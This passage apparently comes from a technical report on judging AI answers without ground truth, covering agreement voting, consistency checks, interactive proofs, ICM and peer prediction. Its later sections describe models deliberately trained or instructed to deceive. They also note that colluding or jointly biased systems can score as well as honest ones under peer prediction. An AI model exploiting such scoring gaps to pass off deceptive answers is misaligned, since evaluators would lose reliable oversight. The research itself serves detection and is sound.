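Several audits have measured how well agreement predicts that an answer is right. The largest, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The participants drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the link was weak. Depending on the model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement ordered the questions perfectly and 0 that it didn't help.

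GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, was the most consistent. It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement told an evaluator almost nothing. Ding's figures for several models imply these likelihood ratios for high agreement, as evidence that the majority answer is right:

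| Model on GPQA | Wrong overall | Wrong at 80%+ agreement | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% | 2.3 |

The Claude figures are rough because they come from a small follow-up with 48 questions and ten samples each. In both families, though, the largest model's samples agreed with each other most, but that agreement was less informative than the next-largest model's.

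Some of the agreement between runs depended on the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across orders only 35% of the time. This is another reason to vary the order of the plans between runs.

The audit has some weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and a few GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys. In a smaller rerun with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

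Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study why wrong answers agree. For each question, they estimated from other runs how often the model gives each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples at those rates. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in GPT-4.1 models' wrong votes on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models tested under a fixed procedure, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. A tendency to favour a particular wrong answer on each question is therefore enough to explain most wrong consensus.

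Reasoning seems to make a model favour particular wrong answers more strongly. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing its weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 38% to 51%.

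Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting was about as useful with reasoning as without it. A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are more likely to look like consensus to an evaluator.

Most of these audits used models well behind the best of late 2026, and newer models may repeat themselves even more. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked models to find the step where an AI agent's failed run went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 models gave the same answer in all three passes on most runs, while the older GPT-5.5 and o3 did so on a minority. Two of the GPT-6 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also named the same step as each other in 47 of 60 runs. Their agreement doesn't show whether they are usually right or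 share the same mistakes.

If a model nearly always repeats its answer, its agreement rate varies little between questions, so it can do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) compared five models acting as AI agents, sampling each decision five times. The more unanimous a model's samples were, the less its agreement rate predicted whether its action was right. For nearly deterministic frontier models, the agreement rate predicted this no better than chance.

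### Polling different models

If copies of one system share its errors, the evaluator could ask other systems instead, though different systems can share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

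Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people split. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked, so shared errors there are less likely to be defensible. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

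The vote lost partly because it counted the weakest model, which scored 0.577, as heavily as the strongest. It still beat 11 of the 15 models and outscored the average of all 15 by about ten percentage points. An evaluator who knows which model is best for the task should generally ask that one. Otherwise, the vote is a better choice than a model picked at random.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Suppose two models each wrongly accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation r. The share that both accept is

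p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% when their errors are independent and 9.8% when the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2%, so in this example making the models more accurate helps more than making their errors less correlated.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general form of this equation and reports correlations of that size among 15 open-weight models. With verdicts read from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, this share was slightly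 higher in cross-family pairs.

Diversity seems to have some value. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100 questions, was on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. But on that benchmark the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right.

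### What the agreement rate is good for

Disagreement among a system's samples is more reliable evidence than agreement. If a system splits 60 to 40 between two answers to a question with one right answer, at least 40% of its samples are wrong. If the samples all agree, they may still all be wrong.

An evaluator can use repeated sampling to find weak points. For example, it could ask the system fifty times for each forecast behind plan A, and send the forecasts that vary most to a transport engineer. This takes more compute than asking the system how confident it is, but it tends to work better. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between samples was the most informative of the confidence signals it tested, though it took about ten times as much inference compute.

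On suitable tasks, agreement can separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. In Althoubi's experiment on MATH-500, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher agreement rate than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 90% of the time. The figure was between 81% and 89% on the other benchmarks. The evaluator has to check agreement rates against known answers to find out how well this works for its own system and type of question.

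Agreement can also show when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus, and it used 60% fewer samples on average without increasing the vote's error rate. The saved samples could go to questions on which the system's answers still disagree.

Those questions need a source that is better at answering them. Ding also simulated sending low-agreement questions from smaller GPT-4.1 models to GPT-4.1. This gave at best 36% accuracy, compared with 40% from using GPT-4.1 mini for everything, because GPT-4.1 was more consistent but no more accurate on these questions.

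## Checking whether different answers fit together

Asking the system for the same forecast fifty times shows how much its answers vary, but not whether they are right. An evaluator can learn more by asking different questions whose correct answers must obey a known rule.

Suppose the system gives plan A a 40% chance of carrying more than 100,000 passengers a day. In a separate conversation, it gives A a 30% chance of carrying more than 80,000. A line that carries more than 100,000 people also carries more than 80,000, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. The evaluator can therefore tell that at least one forecast is wrong, even without knowing the right figures.

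A consistency check tests whether a system's answers fit together. If they don't, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Passing proves much less, because a system can be consistently wrong. If it underestimates every maintenance cost by 20%, its estimates for the separate lines will still add up to its estimate for the whole network. If right answers always pass a check and wrong answers pass it 90% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

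### Violations in chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Programmers have long tested software by running it on related inputs and comparing the results, a method called metamorphic testing. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using it on AI systems whose individual decisions people can't judge. The evaluator picks related inputs, works out what relation must hold between the correct answers, and looks for cases where the system's answers violate it.

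The chess tests mainly used Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Other tests used language models to make forecasts and bail decisions. In the table, a large violation means a gap of more than 0.25 on Leela's scale, a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for forecasts, or a switch from denying bail to granting it.

| System | Rule | Large violations |
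|---|---|---|
| Leela | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing | 0.6% |
| Leela | Playing the engine's own best move leaves the expected result the same | 0.2% |
| Leela | Playing the only legal move leaves the expected result the same | 0.05% |
| Leela | Swapping the two players' positions changes nothing | 0.01% |
| GPT-4 | An event and its opposite have probabilities that sum to 1 | 10.9% |
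| GPT-4 | Rewording a question leaves the forecast the same | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | Sports records and running totals move in one direction over the years | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 | Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | A worse criminal record can't turn a refusal of bail into approval | 5% |

Leela's failures were rare but sometimes severe. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. A novice who couldn't find a better move could still see from the two numbers that something was wrong. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven.

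Random testing misses many of the worst failures, so finding none does not show that a model has none. Using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered the positions with the largest gaps, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many severe failures as with random positions. They saw a similar effect with a model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact of the case changed the verdict only when the model was already close to undecided, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts. That attack needed access to the model's internal workings, which an evaluator may not have.

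### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Most of those language models' forecasts concerned events years away, so nobody could check whether the consistent ones were also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used questions that had already resolved, but only after the models' training data ended. They tested ten rules and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast n, the profit is

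−2 log(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n))

If the market maker puts up a dollar, forecasts of 50% and 60% lose about one cent. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they lose almost six cents because an error matters more when a forecast is close to certain.

Models with fewer violations tended to forecast better, but this depended heavily on the rule. The most informative rule was that P(A) × P(B if A) must equal P(A and B). Violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke the rule more were, if anything, better forecasters. The researchers tested a small set of models, and part of the link reflects that stronger models do better on both measures.

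Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini forecast several related questions, then adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. Violations of the targeted rule fell, but accuracy and consistency with the other rules did not reliably improve. Someone who answers 50% to everything would pass several of the ten checks, including the one that requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more readily than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its violations, even though the training did not target consistency.

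Current models pass many of the simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on a harder rule, the law of total probability. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that the tunnel in plan A will hit wet ground, an 80% chance of going over budget if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of going over budget must then be

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

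If the system says 25% when asked directly, its answers don't fit together.

Potash asked each question in a separate conversation and computed the true probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that were on average within two percentage points of the figure their other answers implied. But consistent answers could still be wrong. On the log-odds scale Potash used, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were on average 0.08 from the figures its other answers implied and 0.34 from the true probabilities.

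Within each model, a direct answer's average error was two to five times as large when it was far from the implied figure as when the two nearly matched. Part of this is unavoidable, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the evaluator can't assume that either figure is more accurate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, the implied figure was usually closer to the truth, whereas for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answers had smaller errors on average.

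Some apparent inconsistency comes from how the evaluator obtains the answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared two ways of getting probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. When the researchers read them from how likely the model was to begin its answer with each word, the sum was off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.12 when the model stated its probabilities in words.

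### When related questions amount to proof

For some problems, an evaluator can choose related questions that almost always expose a false claim. Blum and Kannan (1995) developed this idea as program checking in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A checker tests a program's answer by running the same program on related inputs, without assuming the program is correct. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, contrasts this with formal verification, which establishes before a program runs that it is correct on every input. A checker gives a probabilistic guarantee for one input, which is enough for an evaluator with one decision to make.

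One of their checkers deals with graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as stations joined by track. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one produces the other. Even 20 points can be renamed in about 2.4 billion billion ways, so the evaluator can't try them all.

If the system says that graphs G and H are isomorphic, the evaluator can ask further questions to find out how their points match. Wikipedia's *Graph isomorphism problem* describes the procedure. The evaluator marks a point in G and a point in H, then asks whether the marked graphs are still isomorphic. If the system says no, the evaluator tries a different point in H. Repeating this for each point in G produces either a complete matching, which the evaluator can check link by link, or a contradiction in the system's answers.

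If the system says that G and H are not isomorphic, it has no renaming to show. The evaluator can test the claim like this:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose G or H.
2. Shuffle the names of the chosen graph's points at random.
3. Show the system the shuffled graph and ask which one it came from.
4. Repeat with a new coin toss and a new shuffle.

If the claim is true, the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals, and a system that can tell them apart will always name the right one. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph matches both, so the system can only guess and will be wrong half the time. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Blum and Kannan's version works the same way, except that it asks the program whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G and whether it is isomorphic to H.

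### Why the coin has to be secret

A small example shows why the system can only guess when the claim is false. Let G be a line with three stations in the order A–B–C, and let H be A–C–B. They are isomorphic, since swapping the names B and C turns one into the other. A random shuffle of either graph puts each station in the middle a third of the time, so a line with A in the middle is exactly as likely under G as under H. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin.

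If the system could see the coin, or predict it because the evaluator always alternated between G and H, it could defend a false claim in every round. The secret coin also solves the problem of shared errors. Fresh tosses are independent however the system reasons, so the evaluator can multiply together the chances that a false claim survives each round.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the graphs are isomorphic, because the system may just be bad at telling graphs apart. But it does mean the evaluator shouldn't accept the system's claim on this evidence.

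This kind of test works only if the evaluator can make up questions whose answers it already knows, and if the system can't answer them reliably when its claim is false. Shuffling meets both conditions for graphs. Nobody has an equivalent for "plan A is better than plan B". The evaluator can rename the stations, but it can't generate disguised plans that only a system with an accurate view of A could rank correctly.

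The graph test is an interactive proof, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every precisely stated problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. Proposals for AI debate draw on this result. Program checking is more restrictive, because the program answers only questions of its own kind. For example, it is easy to check that a timetable exists once someone supplies it, but there is no such short proof that none exists. Many timetabling problems are NP-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that such problems are checkable in a broader sense, provided that a special type of proof exists.

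### When the person makes mistakes

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the evaluator shuffles, records and compares everything correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops this assumption. Let q be the highest chance that a properly performed check passes a false claim, and let c be the lowest chance that the person performs it properly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so the chance that a false claim passes one round is at most

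1 − c(1 − q)

Mistakes also threaten true claims, because the evaluator rejects a claim after one failed check. If the system always responds adequately, a true claim survives n rounds with a probability of at least cⁿ. For the graph test, where q is one half, the two formulas give these guarantees:

| Checks performed properly | Rounds | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
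|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5.0% | 59% |
| 90% | 20 | 1 in 156,000 | 12% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 99% | 20 | 1 in 860,000 | 82% |

More rounds of review protect against false claims but make it harder to accept true ones. A review can therefore be too long or too short, and if the reviewer is careless, there may be no length that works.

The number of rounds needed also depends on how much of the evidence a false claim would affect. If two graphs are isomorphic, each round of the graph test has an even chance of exposing the false claim that they are not. The paper's main example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random spot check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. An organiser who performs 90% of checks properly would need 332 passes in a row to reduce the chance of accepting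 a bad schedule to 5%, and would almost certainly make some mistakes in doing so. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. Random questions about the network would probably miss Plan A's low bridge for the same reason.

Splitting a check into smaller ones helps if each is much easier. Suppose the system claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. To check this, the evaluator can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. This catches a wrong product at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about effort and concentration, five such checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who redoes the whole multiplication once. Halving the assumed mental load of the full multiplication almost erases this advantage,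 and nobody has measured these quantities in people.

Ordinary cross-examination, in which the evaluator asks about whatever looks weakest, has no known value of q. The same paper reports simulations in which one model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any revision, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair did better on the same exam, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

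### Designing a consistency check

An evaluator can build a check for the transit plans in four steps:

1. Pick a rule that right answers must obey and wrong answers would probably break. Rules that link several quantities, such as the law of total probability, tend to reveal more than asking for an event and its opposite. The evaluator should also confirm that the rule really applies, because two versions of a question can differ in meaning.
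2. Hide which answers it will compare. Each question should go in a separate conversation, since a system that sees them together can make its answers match. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both at once, large violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If the evaluator has a full list of requirements, it can draw some at random and still spend other questions on whatever looks suspicious.
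3. Vary the wording. Potash asked some questions in three forms and found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's included a larger part that persisted under every wording, which averaging would not remove.
4. Count the violations, using a threshold chosen in advance. Paleka and colleagues counted anything at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. To convert a pass into a likelihood ratio, the evaluator also needs to know how often right and wrong answers pass the same check, which it can estimate from similar questions with known answers.

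## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

A consistency check needs a rule that the evaluator already knows, and few known rules connect the verdict on plan A with the verdicts on other plans. But if the system judged A and forty other plans by the same standard, someone who read the other forty verdicts should be able to guess the verdict on A. Two recent methods have a language model make such guesses. They give high scores to answers that predict one another well, and neither needs ground truth.

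### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole set of claims as true or false. They use a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = a × P(D) − I(D)

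P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute it, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant a sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

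Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 are mutually exclusive, as are claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are made up, and a = 1.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each hidden label | P(D) | Contradictions | U(D) |
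|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The first set scores highest because its labels all follow an idea of harmlessness that the model already has. The second set's labels also follow a single idea, but one that is less natural to the model. The all-true set is the most predictable and would score highest without the penalty for contradictions.

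With thousands of claims, there are far too many sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually. Wen and colleagues usually start with about eight random labels. With the four claims and one random label, the search might go like this:

1. Claim 1 randomly gets the label True. The model gives this a probability of 0.2, so the score is −1.61.
2. The search picks claim 2, and the model labels it True, which contradicts claim 1. The search compares the consistent ways to label the pair and keeps the best one, which changes claim 1 to False. If each label now has a probability of 0.8, the score rises to −0.45.
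3. The search picks claim 3, and the model labels it False. If each of the three labels has a probability of 0.85, the score slips to −0.49. ICM accepts some changes that lower the score, though less often when the drop is large or the search is nearly over. It would almost certainly accept this one.
4. The search picks claim 4, and the model labels it True. The score is now −0.42, the best in the table.

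The repair in step 2 matters because Wen and colleagues start with a = 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions very small by comparison. At that setting, the all-true set in the table would score −12.3, higher than the correct set's −21.1.

### How ICM compared with human labels

Wen and colleagues trained or prompted the same model with ICM's labels, then tested it on new examples. They compared the results with those from using true labels or, for the task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses, ordinary human labels.

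| Task | With ICM's labels | With the comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a grade-school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

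People who tried the blog task were right only 60% of the time, so in this case a method that used no labels drew out an ability that human supervisors lacked.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant against the reward model. For a second assistant, they used a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the first did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

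The scores in that comparison came from another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than from people. ICM did less well in a direct test of the two reward models. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two of the hardest test sets, it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other reward models were near chance.

### The sun-poem test

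Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined an evaluator who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned it. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

The model's notion of a good poem doesn't involve the sun, so maximising coherence doesn't steer the search towards the evaluator's preference. ICM finds a concept that is salient to the model, meaning one the model readily uses to make predictions. On the maths problems, that concept was close to correctness. If the transit evaluator cares most about sparing one old neighbourhood but never says so, ICM may rank the plans consistently but ignore the neighbourhood.

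Stating the preference doesn't always help. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models political statements whose accuracy was uncorrelated with their political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In another test, they added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than two points for most methods, presumably because tense is less salient.

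Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which takes more compute. Bootstrapping feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples for the next round, and it had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no right answer, hoping the methods would be less confident about the opinions. According to their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

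### Attempts to reproduce ICM

In the 2026 post *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that they had trouble reproducing the original results, even though they ran the official code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On the chatbot responses, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. An evaluator without true labels would not have known to stop at 75%.

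Much simpler methods came close to ICM's published results. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its performance with no examples and with many correctly labelled ones. Bootstrapping and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. On these benchmarks, examples seem to help mostly by showing the model what the task looks like, and full mutual predictability may add little.

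Two of the main results also look weaker than they first did. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the true labels. For example, it grouped the claims that London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are each the biggest European city that isn't a national capital. All four are false, and the rule forced them to share a label, so a model that was sure the Rome claim was false would also label the other three correctly. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model scored about 75% with no examples and 78% with true labels. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% and 80%, which left much more room for ICM to improve on the untrained model. The model still beats people on this task, but ICM may account for less of its performance.

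The match with true labels may also depend on the training sets being small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on true labels gained around ten percentage points, while their unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing. They didn't test ICM at that size.

### How peer prediction scores an answer

ICM has one model judge a whole set of labels. Peer prediction compares answers from several systems to the same question, and it comes from economics, where researchers use it to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One system's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading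 the source's. The source scores

log P(target | source) − log P(target)

The method pairs each system with every other system and uses each one's answer to predict the other's. An answer scores well if reading it makes the other answers easier to predict.

Suppose two systems each answer whether plan A or plan B is better. The plans are equally likely to be better, and each system privately reaches the right view 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their views match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Before reading the source's answer, an expert given these probabilities assigns 0.5 to each answer the target could give. Afterwards, it assigns 0.68 to the target giving the same answer as the source and 0.32 to the target giving the other one. The source therefore scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the answers match and log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if they don't.

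| What the source reports | What the target reports | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own view | Its own view | 0.07 |
| Always A | Its own view | −0.07 |
| The opposite of its view | Its own view | −0.21 |
| The opposite of its view | The opposite of its view | 0.07 |
| The plan with the tidier map | The plan with the tidier map | 0.31 |

If the target answers honestly, the source scores highest by answering honestly too. But two systems that both lie score as high as two that both tell the truth, and two that both base their answers on the tidier map score more than four times as high.

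### The honesty theorems

Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem about this score. It assumes that all the systems and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of private answers is. Under that assumption, if everyone is honest, no participant can expect to score higher by changing only its own behaviour, which makes honesty a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

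Honesty still isn't the only equilibrium, as the two liars in the table show. The theorem also covers only systems that report their private answer or some transformation of it, so it doesn't apply to two systems that follow a shared cue such as the tidier map. An honest answer here is one the system believes, which may be wrong.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. A weak expert is unlikely to know how often two much stronger systems agree. Their second theorem drops this assumption, but requires large pools of systems and experts whose priors are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if each pool has at least this many members:

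(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + K/δ)

K is the number of possible answers, and ε is the most that anyone could gain by being the only one to lie. I limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, and L limits how far the priors can differ. For a choice between two plans, with I + L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each pool needs at least 626 members. Even then, the possible gain from lying, up to 0.1, is larger than the 0.07 that an honest source earns in the example. An evaluator also cannot fill the pools with copies of one system.

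### Weak experts against deceptive models

The method has worked with much smaller pools than the theorem requires. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then generated new answers with four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive. A single expert with 135 million parameters scored these answers. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training it on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

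In a separate test, the researchers checked how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Models acting as ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to improve as the size gap grew, and still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

Qiu and colleagues suggest a reason. A capable expert can often work out the answer alone, so it learns little from an honest source. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it a great deal and a deceptive one does more damage.

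The pattern is not smooth, though. In one comparison of honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest version scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one. The correlation between an individual answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with the 0.5-billion expert and −0.16 with the 7-billion one, so an evaluator who picked the larger expert would have tended to favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues advise testing several experts on questions with known answers, which means the method still needs some ground truth.

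How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Average scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. A choice between transit plans involves some engineering that resembles mathematics, but also many judgments that don't.

### Coherence as regularisation

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper with the same first author as the work on peer prediction, proposes an explanation for why answers that predict one another should be true. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of their joint probability under a model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but it conditions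 each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

In their example, a model gives a 30% chance that someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and splits the rest equally between the four combinations of mustard and ketchup, at 17.5% each. Taken separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% against 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a joint probability of only 17.5%, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both.

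Negative coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's probabilities. Preferring coherent answers is therefore a form of regularisation, which penalises complicated explanations so that a learner doesn't fit chance patterns in its data. The paper proves that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the probabilities closest to the process that generated the data. A pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available.

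The guarantee itself can be very weak. If the right answers take b bits to describe and the learner has N labelled examples, its accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

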